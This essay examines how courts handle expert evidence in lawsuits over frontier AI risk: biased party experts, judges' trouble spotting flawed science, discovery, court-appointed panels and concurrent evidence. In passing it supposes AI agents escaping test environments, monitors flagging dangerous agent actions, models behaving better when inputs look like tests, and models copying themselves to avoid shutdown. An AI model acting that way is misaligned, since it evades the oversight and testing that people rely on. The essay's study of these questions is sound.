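Parties also choose their witnesses. Suppose one expert in ten thinks a model is too dangerous to release, and a claimant interviews 20 experts picked at random. The chance that none of them holds this view is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the claimant has about an 88% chance of finding a witness. The developer can easily find someone who disagrees. The court then hears one expert on each side, even though the field is divided nine to one.

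| Experts interviewed | View held by 1 in 100 | View held by 1 in 10 | View held by 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 76% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

These figures probably understate the problem, because lawyers read articles and social media posts and approach the experts who already agree with them, rather than picking experts at random.

The judge learns very little about how common the view is from the witness's appearance in court. Twenty interviews would almost certainly find a supporter if half of the field held the view, and would have an 88% chance of finding one if only a tenth did. Such a witness is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely to appear when the field is evenly split as when a tenth of it holds the view. If the judge had picked one expert at random, a supporter would be five times as likely in the evenly split field.

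Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled the same difficulty. In the adversarial system, the court bases its estimate on the most favourable evidence from each side, while in the idealised inquisitorial system it averages a neutral sample. Neither was always better, because the parties have better information and the neutral investigator has no side to favour. How expert opinion is distributed matters a great deal. If nine experts put the chance of another escape at 2% and one puts it at 40%, a judge who takes the midpoint of the two extremes gets 21%, while the average of all ten is about 6%. If opinions were spread evenly on both sides of the truth, the extremes would roughly cancel out.

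A minority view can be right. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and a rule against experts with unpopular views would have excluded the people who predicted this. The judge should hear the minority expert and also find out how many specialists agree, perhaps from a survey that wasn't conducted for the lawsuit.

Lawyers can select favorable test results as well as favorable experts. If an unsafe model has a one in ten chance of passing a particular test by luck, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one pass. US federal rules make this hard to detect, because a party can usually keep a consultant's work secret if it doesn't call the consultant as a witness. English judges have more control over the choice of experts, because they can make a party disclose its first expert's report before allowing it to switch to another expert.

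Experts partly select themselves by choosing whom they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Of these, 68% would take a capital case from either side or from the court, 20% would take none, and 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution. This last group opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. AI safety researchers who dislike the frontier companies may similarly refuse to testify for them, while many of the people best placed to criticise a developer work for one.

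### How hiring changes an expert's opinion

Selection can't explain all of the disagreement between party experts, because an expert's opinion may also shift after a party hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated the two effects in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning experts to sides at random. They trained forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to use two standard tools for assessing offenders, then hired 108 of them to score the same real case files. A lawyer told some they were working for the prosecution and others they were working for the defence.

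According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert spent 15 minutes with the lawyer, and only four guessed that the job was an experiment. On the 40-point Psychopathy Checklist, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

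The largest difference between prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert was biased. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, a tool that leaves less to the expert's judgement.

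Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse. Those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 out of 100, and those working for the defence at about 20, but this difference was not significant. The two sides showed a small, barely significant difference in which evidence they considered most important, and a structured method for comparing explanations did not reduce that difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same case materials and letters from the hiring side. Only one set produced a bias.

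The evidence suggests that being hired by one side can bias a competent expert, but the size of the effect varies a lot. No comparable experiment with AI experts seems to exist. The difference between the two scoring tools suggests that the bias would be larger for red-team findings and safety cases, which depend heavily on judgement, than for a computer-marked test. But even in such a test, the expert chooses the instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model.

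Experts can also favour a side in how they report a result that both sides accept. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey by Chevalier and colleagues of 109 evaluators of sexual offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting a score that made the risk sound as low as possible. An AI developer's expert could likewise report one escape in every 1,000 test runs, while the state's expert reports one every two weeks. Both figures would be correct if the developer did about 25,000 runs a year.

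### Whether judges and jurors notice bad science

Hearing opposing experts works only if the person deciding the case can recognise which expert has the better evidence. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court assumed that cross-examination and opposing evidence would help jurors deal with weak science. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people the same case with either sound or flawed research. If the safeguards work, people should trust the flawed research less than the sound research, not just trust all experts less.

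In *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors*, Levett and Kovera (2008) had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of the defence expert's research varied. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained the research's flaws. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony and more likely to convict, whether the defence expert's research was good or bad.

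That kind of general doubt helps the side without the burden of proof, so a developer being sued could benefit from hiring almost any qualified person to disagree with the claimant's expert.

Cross-examination has a mixed record of helping jurors spot flaws in expert evidence. In research that the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no untreated control group for comparison, but not that a test measured the wrong thing. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises an experiment with 192 mock jurors in which the expert admitted under questioning that her expectations might have made an intelligence test invalid. The admission did not improve the jurors' evaluations.

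Opposing experts can succeed if they show jurors the problem. In one study that Kovera reviews, an expert used a visual demonstration to explain how each flaw in the research undermined its conclusion, and jurors then did distinguish good research from bad. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested three kinds of defence expert on 1,716 jury-eligible adults. One explained the general risk of error in fingerprint matching, another said that this fingerprint was unsuitable for comparison, and a third said that it wasn't the defendant's. All three changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, but the two who had examined the fingerprint had the most effect. The experiment didn't test whether people reached the right answer, but it suggests that an AI expert who has rerun the developer's evaluation will be more persuasive than one who only criticises such evaluations in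 general.

Studies of judges matter even more for the AI suits, because a judge alone will decide whether to grant an injunction. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave judges descriptions of an expert's study that was either sound or seriously flawed. 17% said they would admit the evidence, and its quality made no difference to their decisions. Judges with scientific training rated sound research more highly than other judges did, but they were no better at noticing a missing control group. In the later intelligence-test study, 111 judges were as willing to admit an unreliable test as a reliable one. In another experiment, 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude the expert however good the research was, so a motion to exclude an expert is little evidence that the research is flawed.

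In the Dutch study *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, de Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025) gave 133 criminal justice professionals, including 71 judges, one sound forensic report and one unsound report. The unsound reports contained three unsupported claims and two examples of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. On average, the participants could not tell the sound reports from the unsound ones. Participants who had not noticed the flaws also examined reports less critically if the reports came from a well-known institution.

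The same fallacy could easily appear in an AI case. Suppose a monitoring system catches every dangerous action by an AI agent and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An expert might say that a flagged action is 99% likely to be dangerous. But if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor will flag about 100 harmless actions for each dangerous one, so the true figure is about 1%. An opposing expert can quickly demonstrate this, and party experts are most useful for correcting errors like this.

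Nobody appears to have tested judges or jurors on evidence about frontier AI, and the psychology studies don't show how often they would misjudge it. Most participants read a short summary or a transcript, while a real judge may hear weeks of argument and can ask questions. On the other hand, the flaws they had to spot were textbook ones. A model that behaves better when its input looks like a test is a much less familiar problem, and there is little reason to expect judges to spot it without help.

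### An experiment with known answers

In a real trial, researchers usually can't tell whether the jury was right. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) avoided this problem by using two-choice questions from a school mathematics test. Participants gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each question, the researchers showed the answer to two "experts" drawn from the participants. One expert earned money whenever somebody answered correctly, and the other whenever somebody answered incorrectly. Everyone knew this, but not which expert was which.

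In some versions, the experts had to pay a fine for lying, or the researchers checked the experts' statements and replaced any false ones. In others, the experts gave reasons and replied to each other. The table shows estimated average earnings in cents per question, first for participants with lower and higher mathematics scores, then for easy and hard questions.

| Condition | Lower scores | Higher scores | Easy questions | Hard questions |
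|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two opposing experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Researchers check every statement | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

Hearing two experts contradict each other without giving reasons did not help the weaker participants, but it did help on hard questions, perhaps because the experts lied less than they could have. In an earlier paper on these experiments, *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), Boudreau and McCubbins found more truth-telling than game theory predicts. Hearing the experts exchange reasons helped weaker participants a great deal, but on hard questions it was no better than hearing them contradict each other without reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that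 the exchange became a series of accusations.

On hard questions, participants lost money when there was a 50% chance of a check, but earned 43 cents when the researchers added a $1 fine for anyone caught lying. The fine worked surprisingly well given that a successful liar could earn about $5.50, but the results for occasional checks were erratic.

Most disputes about AI risk resemble the hard questions, so arguments between experts may help less than lawyers hope. Fines and checks also worked because the researchers knew the answer. A court can come close to those conditions for claims about the past, such as how many agents escaped, because it can check testimony against the logs, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury. It can't do so for a forecast of extinction, because nobody can prove that an expert's sincere-sounding opinion was a lie.

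### Documents and sworn answers

The checks that helped in the experiment depend on access to the facts, and litigation can force a developer to provide that access. In US courts, the parties can demand internal documents, question witnesses under oath before trial, and ask to inspect or test things the other side controls. In federal court, a hired expert must normally file a report that gives the reasons for every opinion, the data considered, and the fee, and lists the cases in which the expert testified during the previous four years.

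Lawyers can also require a company to choose someone to testify for it under oath, and that person must find out what the company knows. The states suing OpenAI could use this procedure to ask how many test runs the company carried out, a number missing from the public counts of incidents. An outside adviser who relies on a developer's cooperation can only request that number. A judge can also order access for a court-appointed expert, but the opposing party's lawyers often have the strongest reason to work out what information is missing and argue for getting it.

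Courts have already used these powers on AI companies. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. But disclosure is slow, and companies resist it, as California says OpenAI did when the state subpoenaed it. A judge deciding on a temporary injunction may have to rule before the useful documents arrive.

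A developer can also ask for a protective order, which limits who sees its trade secrets and what they may do with them. The federal court in Northern California has a model order for cases involving highly sensitive technology. It lets a company object to an outside expert before that person sees protected material. Under the order, experts read source code on a secured computer without internet access and can print only limited portions.

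Such restrictions are reasonable for code that a rival could copy, and especially for test results that explain how to make a weapon. But they make claims about AI harder to check. Experts who work for a competing developer will probably be kept out, which excludes many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Those admitted can't show their findings to colleagues or publish them, so the court loses the outside criticism that *Daubert* treats as a sign of reliability. They may also be unable to warn a regulator about a dangerous fault unless the order allows it.

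The expert also needs to run the model, perhaps thousands of times, because reading code in a locked room can't replace those tests. If the expert runs them on the developer's computers, the developer's staff may be able to see every prompt and work out the other side's strategy. A judge could order the developer to supply enough computing time and to keep its lawyers from reading the expert's tests until the expert has filed a report. The judge would also have to decide who pays for the computing, since a state government may be able to afford thousands of test runs that a family suing over one death can't.

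## Do court-appointed and jointly questioned experts improve decisions?

Even an expert who gets enough time on a developer's computers works for one side. A judge who wants tests that neither side controls can appoint an expert, make the parties share one, or have opposing experts testify together. Researchers know a fair amount about how often courts follow neutral experts, but much less about how often those experts are right.

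### Rule 706 step by step

Suppose a federal judge needs to know how often a developer's AI agents break out of their test environment, and the parties' experts give rates that differ by a factor of 100. Either party or the judge can propose a neutral expert, and the judge may order the parties to explain why one should not be appointed. *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, in the U.S. Code, lets the judge ask both sides for nominations and appoint anyone they agree on. The judge may also appoint someone neither side suggested, if that person is willing to serve.

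Judges usually come up with the idea of appointing an expert, and they often choose the expert without suggestions from the parties. For *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) interviewed 68 federal judges who had made such appointments. Of the 61 who said where the idea came from, 54 said it was their own. In 41 of 66 appointments, the judge chose the expert without the parties' suggestions, and in 29 of those the judge relied on personal or professional contacts. One judge got names and a suitable hourly rate from his wife, who worked in the field. A judge in San Francisco who relied on such contacts to find an AI expert could easily choose a former employee of the defendant.

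The judge must tell the expert what to do, either in writing, with a copy for the court file, or at a conference that the parties can attend. The wording affects how much the expert is asked to decide. One judge told a computer expert to explain the technology and leave the decision to the court, while another asked an expert whether a device infringed a patent. In the AI example, asking "How dangerous is this model?" would invite an opinion on the whole case. The judge could avoid this by telling the expert to run a particular version 10,000 times under stated conditions and report every escape.

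Judges usually split the expert's fee between the parties and let the winner recover its share. A judge can order one side to pay the whole fee in advance, which would help a family suing a large AI company, but most judges were very reluctant to do that. Many said that if one party had no money, they would decide the case on the evidence they had.

The expert must then tell the parties the findings. According to FindLaw's *Assisting the Court*, any party may depose the expert (question them under oath before trial), the judge or any party may call the expert to testify, and every party may cross-examine, including the one that called the expert. Cecil and Willging found formal depositions in only about a quarter of the cases they studied. The rule has no provision on whether the judge may talk to the expert privately. More than half of the judges who answered this question had talked to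 the expert privately, although about half kept to practical matters such as the expert's availability.

If there is a jury, the judge decides whether to tell it that the court appointed the expert. The drafters wrote in a note to *Rule 706* that this power seemed "essential if the use of court appointed experts is to be fully effective". Some judges tell the jury but add that the appointment does not entitle the expert's testimony to extra weight. Both sides can still call their own experts, so a neutral expert often adds a third opinion rather than giving the court a single agreed one.

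Rule 706 applies only in federal courts, but California's Evidence Code gives state judges a similar power to appoint experts. The judge in the state's suit against OpenAI could use it.

### Why judges seldom appoint anyone

Cecil and Willging also surveyed every active federal trial judge, and 431 of 537 replied. Only 86, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and just over half of those 86 had done so only once. Together, the 86 judges had made about 225 appointments. Yet 87% of the judges who gave an opinion thought a neutral expert could help in some cases. Cecil says in CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* that when the research began in 1990, there were far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than examples of them.

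When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why, 50 said that few cases need such unusual help, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral person (14), the problem of payment (14), noticing the need too late (13) or not knowing the procedure (11). Judges could give more than one reason.

The most common objection would not apply to a suit over frontier AI, which is both rare and technically demanding. Timing is a bigger problem. Judges often learn only just before trial that the parties' experts disagree irreconcilably, when a neutral expert would need months to do any work. A judge sitting without a jury can adjourn. Of the 22 late appointments in the study, 21 were in trials before a judge alone, and the one in a jury trial was for a simple handwriting comparison. The main AI suits ask for injunctions, which judges decide, so a late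 appointment would be feasible in them, but it would be much less useful when the state wants a temporary order at once.

### What happens when they do

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the court had resolved the disputed issue consistently with the neutral expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes and two said no. In the other five cases, the expert had only explained the technical evidence, or the judge had combined the advice with other information.

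Judges had usually appointed neutral experts because one side had no credible expert or because the two sides' experts had cancelled each other out, and then almost any new evidence will sway the outcome. Twenty-one of the 51 judges also volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only or the most important influence. The 88% figure therefore doesn't prove that neutral experts decide that share of the cases in which they appear. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody checked whether the experts were right.

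One case in the study suggests how a neutral expert can improve a decision. Opponents of a new school for children with multiple disabilities claimed that its site lay on an earthquake fault. Excellent experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled against the opponents for failing to prove their case, but thought this unfair because the defendants had blocked the tests. After the trial, the judge reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead.

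A suit over an AI model could easily reach the same point, with two good experts arguing about a system that only one side has been able to test. The expert in the school case helped mainly by working out which tests would answer the question, and the judge had the power to order them. A neutral expert who only read both sides' reports on an AI model and added another opinion would help much less.

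### The breast-implant panel

The fullest test of neutral experts in American courts began in 1996. Women across the country were suing the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that silicone had caused immune system and connective tissue diseases. The federal courts eventually sent about 27,000 of these cases to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama for pretrial preparation. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) examines the panel that Pointer appointed and compares it with a smaller one in Oregon.

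Each side's support for neutral experts appears to have depended on who would choose them. A manufacturer suggested a national panel in 1994, but Pointer refused because of the expense and the pace of new research. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon began appointing their own experts. The claimants' lawyers, fearing that they could not afford to fight a series of local panels, then asked Pointer for a national one, and this time the manufacturers objected.

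A six-person selection panel spent about six months telephoning hundreds of scientists. It excluded anyone who had studied the effects of implants or taken a public position on them. It also gave candidates a conflict-of-interest form, which revealed much that had not come up in conversation. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, then declined to sign the form because he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. The panel recruited an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist, each of whom had declined at least once before agreeing. It had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year.

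The report took more than two years to produce, and the parties sent the experts over 2,000 documents. Pointer asked whether the published research gave a scientific basis for claiming that implants caused these diseases, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's answer. In November 1998 the panel reported that it had found no such basis. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, and the toxicologist concluded that silicone did not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe in animals. A separate review by the Institute of Medicine reached similar conclusions in 1999.

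That agreement is the best available evidence that a neutral panel can get a hard scientific question right, though both groups read largely the same studies. Diana Zuckerman of the Institute for Women's Policy Research, a critic quoted in California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*, accepted that the published research supported the panel's conclusion but thought it covered only a small part of the subject. Her objection would be much stronger in an AI case. Independent scientists had published many studies of implants, whereas a panel limited to published work on a frontier model would mostly read what the developer had chosen to release.

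### The dispute over a panel member

Early in 1999 the claimants' lawyers discovered that one of the four experts had been raising money from manufacturers for a medical conference unrelated to implants. The expert had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not a later $500 from another, and had also accepted $750 for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician who helped the expert was working on research funded by a manufacturer's foreign subsidiary, and nobody had screened the statistician.

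The claimants asked Pointer to remove the expert and withdraw the whole report. He refused. The form had told experts to notify the selection panel of any changes, but the panel had since disbanded, and Pointer had deliberately allowed contact with the companies on other subjects. He found the expert's work impartial. But he ruled that the claimants could cross-examine the expert on camera about the payments, because any trial court that later used the recording would expect them to have had the chance.

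Pointer thought the row reflected a difference between two professions. Scientists mostly criticise a study's contents and take questions about its author's motives as an insult, while lawyers routinely ask about motives. The experts were also shocked that lawyers could demand their private notes. AI researchers who have never testified would probably react similarly, so a judge should explain both practices before they agree to serve.

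### What the panels cost and achieved

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon used a quicker method in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare*. He appointed technical advisers under a court's general power to seek advice, rather than under Rule 706, to help him decide whether to admit the claimants' experts. A prominent biochemist who was also his first cousin helped him find candidates. Neither side objected to the cousin, but lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers.

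| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Help one judge rule on admissibility | Record testimony for trials around the country |
| Time | About four months | About three years |
| Cost of the experts and their selection | About $76,000 | About $940,000 |
| Lawyers for the experts | None | At least $1.16 million |
| Questioning by the parties | One short hearing | Depositions, then eight days of recorded testimony |

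Three of the Oregon advisers found little scientific support for the claimants' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the claimants' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods. Jones still excluded those epidemiologists' testimony, partly because none of the 16 studies they relied on showed a large enough increase in risk to prove causation under Oregon law. A scientifically sound study may not prove enough to win a case, and the judge has to decide whether it meets the legal standard. Similarly, an AI evaluation could be done perfectly and still show, as in the hospital example, that the gang would probably have succeeded without the model.

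The national panel cost roughly $2.3 million, or $84 per case, including about $165,000 for editing the recordings. The Oregon advisers cost far less in total but about $1,100 per case. A panel therefore makes most sense when many courts can use its work. An Oregon state judge sat with Jones at the main hearing, and judges in the state suits against OpenAI could do the same if they wanted to share one set of tests.

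The national panel's influence came mostly from its written report. Claims of serious disease lost much of their settlement value, and judges cited the report, with other evidence, when excluding experts who blamed implants for such diseases. In one federal case, the judge kept the findings from the jury, which awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award because no reliable scientific evidence supported it. The recorded testimony, which Pointer had considered the main product, was still unfinished in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled. Several of the panel's experts thought firmer deadlines could have cut the work to a year. Even a year would be slow for AI, since the developer might have replaced the model twice by then.

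### Neutral experts in technology cases

In 2011 Judge William Alsup appointed James Kearl, an economist at Brigham Young University, in Oracle's suit over Google's use of Java code in Android phones. Oracle's expert had estimated damages at up to about $6 billion, and Alsup wanted an independent estimate. Before a second trial in 2016, Oracle tried to have Kearl removed because he had testified in another case for Samsung, an Android phone maker, but Alsup kept him. The jury then decided that Google's copying was fair use, so it never had to calculate damages.

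Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, describes his similar work as Judge Richard Posner's damages expert in patent litigation, and presents neutral economists as a seldom-used solution when a judge or jury can't tell which side's economist is more credible. Both appointments are rather weak precedents for AI risk, because Kearl and Sidak had to estimate damages from sales figures and contracts, not judge whether a technology was dangerous. The Oracle case does show how quickly a neutral expert in a concentrated industry can acquire a connection with one of the parties or its partners.

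### Do jurors weigh the content or defer to the title?

Lawyers who oppose neutral experts mostly worry that jurors will accept an expert's opinion uncritically once they hear that the court chose the expert. The judges' recollections partly support this. In one set of trials, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who blamed their illnesses on conditions at work. The juries followed the doctor's finding in every case, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the employer. In a series of 16 asbestos cases, jurors agreed with the court's expert in 13.

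Experiments have given less consistent results. Nancy Brekke and colleagues found in 1991 that mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than an expert called by a party, and Cecil and Willging cite this as a reason for caution about their own interviews. In 2000, the psychologists Cooper and Hall reported a mock civil trial in which jurors tended to side with whichever party the court's expert supported. The results may differ because of what else the jurors heard. Being appointed by the court probably makes an expert most persuasive when the parties' experts have already contradicted each other, which is also when real judges make these appointments.

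This evidence doesn't settle whether jurors defer to the title of court-appointed expert. The juries in the workers' cases may have followed the doctor because the doctor had examined everyone and explained the findings well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to have the court's expert rely on a badly flawed study and see whether jurors still agreed. Until somebody shows that jurors notice such flaws, a judge who appoints an AI expert should assume that a mistake by that expert will probably decide the issue, and should give both sides full access to the expert's data.

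### Sharing one expert

England's single joint expert goes further, because the parties may have no experts of their own to challenge the shared one. Each side can send the expert its own instructions. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed a party unhappy with a joint report to get a second opinion, provided the reasons were not fanciful. This safeguard is important for AI cases. A joint expert could sensibly count escapes in a developer's logs, and a party who thought the count looked wrong could ask another engineer to repeat it. But a second opinion on the probability of catastrophe would only show that another expert disagreed.

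In Germany, the judge normally chooses the expert but must accept one the parties agree on. A party can object to an expert for bias on the same grounds that apply to judges. It can also hire its own specialist, but the court treats the specialist's report as part of the party's argument. French judges usually pick experts from lists kept by the courts. The expert meets with the parties and must respond to their written comments before filing a report, which does not bind the judge.

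These systems avoid paid experts who drift towards the side that hired them, and the French meetings can catch errors before the expert has committed to a conclusion. But both the systems and the meetings depend heavily on finding the right person. An official list is useful for building defects and medical injuries, where thousands of people do similar work. A list of people competent to test a frontier model would be short, and many of them would have worked for the same few companies.

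### Questioning experts together

Australian courts and tribunals developed concurrent evidence, which lawyers often call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence side by side. Each explains the main disagreements, comments on the others' answers and can question the other experts. The judge keeps order and also asks questions, and the lawyers can still cross-examine.

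In 2005, Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions on matters such as injury compensation, published an evaluation of its own use of joint questioning of experts. Tribunal members mostly thought that it made the experts more objective and their evidence easier to compare. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the members were judging a procedure they used themselves, and nobody knew the right answers to the cases. A decision-maker may feel better informed after a calm discussion and still choose the wrong expert. Confident experts can also dominate the discussion, which lawyers' questions might have prevented.

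In AI cases, the experts' meeting before joint questioning may be the most useful part of the process. If one expert reports an escape in every 1,000 runs and another reports one in every 100,000, they may have tested different versions, given the agents different tools or defined an escape differently. A lawyer might never think to ask about this, but the experts could find the difference in an afternoon and then run the same test together. The approach helps less when the experts agree on the facts but disagree about the future.

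### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious arrangement in 1967. Scientists on each side of a public controversy would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges. The judges would be capable scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. They would rule only on questions of fact, and elected officials would decide what to do. A presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea in an experiment in 1976.

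The science court never became an institution. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values, since deciding which facts to investigate and how much evidence is enough involves value judgments. They also feared that an official ruling would give a temporary scientific opinion too much authority. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. The farmers who opposed the line wanted the court to consider whether it was needed and who should bear its costs, as well as its effects on health, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

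Kantrowitz's distinction is still useful in a narrower form. A panel from neighbouring fields could answer a factual question such as "How often did this model escape in 10,000 runs?" But "Is this model safe enough to release?" combines a forecast with a decision about how much risk to accept, so a panel that answered it would be making policy. The Minnesota farmers' objection would apply here too, because a panel that only counted escapes would leave out much of what the claimants cared about.

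### Eight weeks of structured disagreement about AI

Nobody seems to have tested these procedures on AI risk in a court, but *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a fairly similar exercise. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading background material, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The worried group were all specialists, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, which is more time than most judges could spend preparing.

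At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the greater attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

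Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. They also agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

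Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for cruxes, meaning questions that should have answers by 2030 and would change their minds. They illustrate a fairly strong crux for a worried participant who starts at 25%. There is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. The two possible results must average out to the starting estimate:

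0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A participant's possible estimates after resolving a crux, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the current estimate. Otherwise, the participant would already have a reason to change it. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, a crux about as strong as the worried participant's might have a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 3.4% and would otherwise lower it to 0.4%. Even after the most reassuring answer, the worried participant's estimate would still be well above the sceptic's estimate after the most alarming one.

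One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one group. The worried participants cared about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, and the sceptics cared about whether lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI to gain power would appear. Forecasts of AI's economic effects, a large part of the public argument, were poor cruxes for both groups.

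The study was small, and the organisers had picked people because they disagreed. Still, it gives reason not to expect concurrent evidence to produce agreement about extinction. Averaging the two final medians would give a judge a figure of about 10%, which represents neither group's view. The list of cruxes is more useful to a court because it identifies the tests the experts think are worth running. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and asking the same people again after the Hugging Face attack would be a good check on that.

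The disagreement may also matter less to the decision than it appears. One sceptic wrote that the policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. A judge should therefore ask opposing experts which policy they would choose, as well as how large they think the risk is.

### Is anyone neutral about AI?

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that no neutral AI expert exists. Cecil and Willging's definition of "neutral" excludes anyone with significant financial, professional or ideological interests in the disputed questions. Many people who have tested frontier models work for a developer, used to, or would like to. Former employees may own shares. Outside evaluators often need developers' permission to test unreleased models, and academics may depend on company grants or computing time. Other researchers get their funding from foundations that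 regard AI as a serious threat.

Public advocacy rules out even more people. When Judge Jones's cousin looked for a rheumatologist in Oregon, he found that a prominent one had written a newspaper article saying implants were safe and that most of the others in the state had endorsed it, so he had to look elsewhere. By that standard, anyone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk or publicly ridiculed it would be unsuitable.

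The study of worried and sceptical forecasters had the same difficulty. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the study, and its staff helped recruit the worried participants. This was reasonable for a study that needed people with strong views, but a court could not choose a neutral panel that way. The European Commission, which can appoint independent experts to evaluate AI models, has to recruit from the same small field.

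Disclosure is the easiest remedy and a good way to exclude the worst candidates. The breast-implant forms show that a signed declaration reveals conflicts that a conversation misses. The declaration has to cover the expert's assistants too, and somebody must be responsible for updating it. But disclosure is a poor way to correct the opinions of the remaining experts, because a judge who knows about a conflict still doesn't know how far to discount the opinion. In an experiment published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who gained if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this interest exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

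Members of a panel with mixed views would at least have conflicts that biased them in different directions. They could settle facts that none of them had reason to dispute and report where they still disagreed, much as Pointer asked his panel whether reasonable scientists might differ. They probably would not agree on a probability of catastrophe. If a judge demanded a single figure, they might only produce a compromise that reflected who had been invited, and the main dispute would become how many seats each camp got.

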